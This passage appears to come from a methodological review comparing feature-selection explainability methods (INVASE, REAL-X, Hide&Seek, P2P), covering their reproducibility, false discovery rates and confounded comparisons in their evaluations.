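INVASE had its highest true positive rate in its own paper, and no later team got close to it. REAL-X's true positive rate was more reproducible. Two rival teams got rates as high as the original, and both found that REAL-X selected the switch for every record. However, its false discovery rate ranged from about 11% to 42%. Someone who adopts REAL-X can expect it to select the switch on a task like this one, but can't predict how many irrelevant features it will also select.

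Hide&Seek's lead over REAL-X is less settled because the comparison changes the replacement values, the penalty schedule and the network size at once. Switching to a linear penalty schedule alone lowered Hide&Seek's average F1 score on the six synthetic tasks from 97.3 to 82.9. The networks have about 3,000 parameters for Hide&Seek, 57,000 for REAL-X and 100,000 for INVASE, and a small network may overfit less on 10,000 records. REAL-X with a small network and a rising penalty would be a useful comparison, since neither change requires giving up random masks.

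The 2025 work on P2P uses larger and more natural images, including ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Vandenhirtz and Vogt set every competing method to hide the same share of the image as P2P, which removes one of the tuning problems in the tabular comparisons. For datasets with object outlines, they also measure the share of selected pixels that lies on the object. A mask can score well without covering the whole object, which is sensible when the goal is a small selection.

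Vandenhirtz and Vogt report that P2P makes more meaningful selections than competing methods while keeping the accuracy of a black box. They too were testing their own method. P2P fills hidden regions with black and trains its two networks jointly, so its results test the selection of whole regions and can't show whether random masks or sampled values would help at this scale. The Llama 3 experiment by Puli and colleagues can't show this either, because although its model was far larger, it had no trained selector or surrogate.
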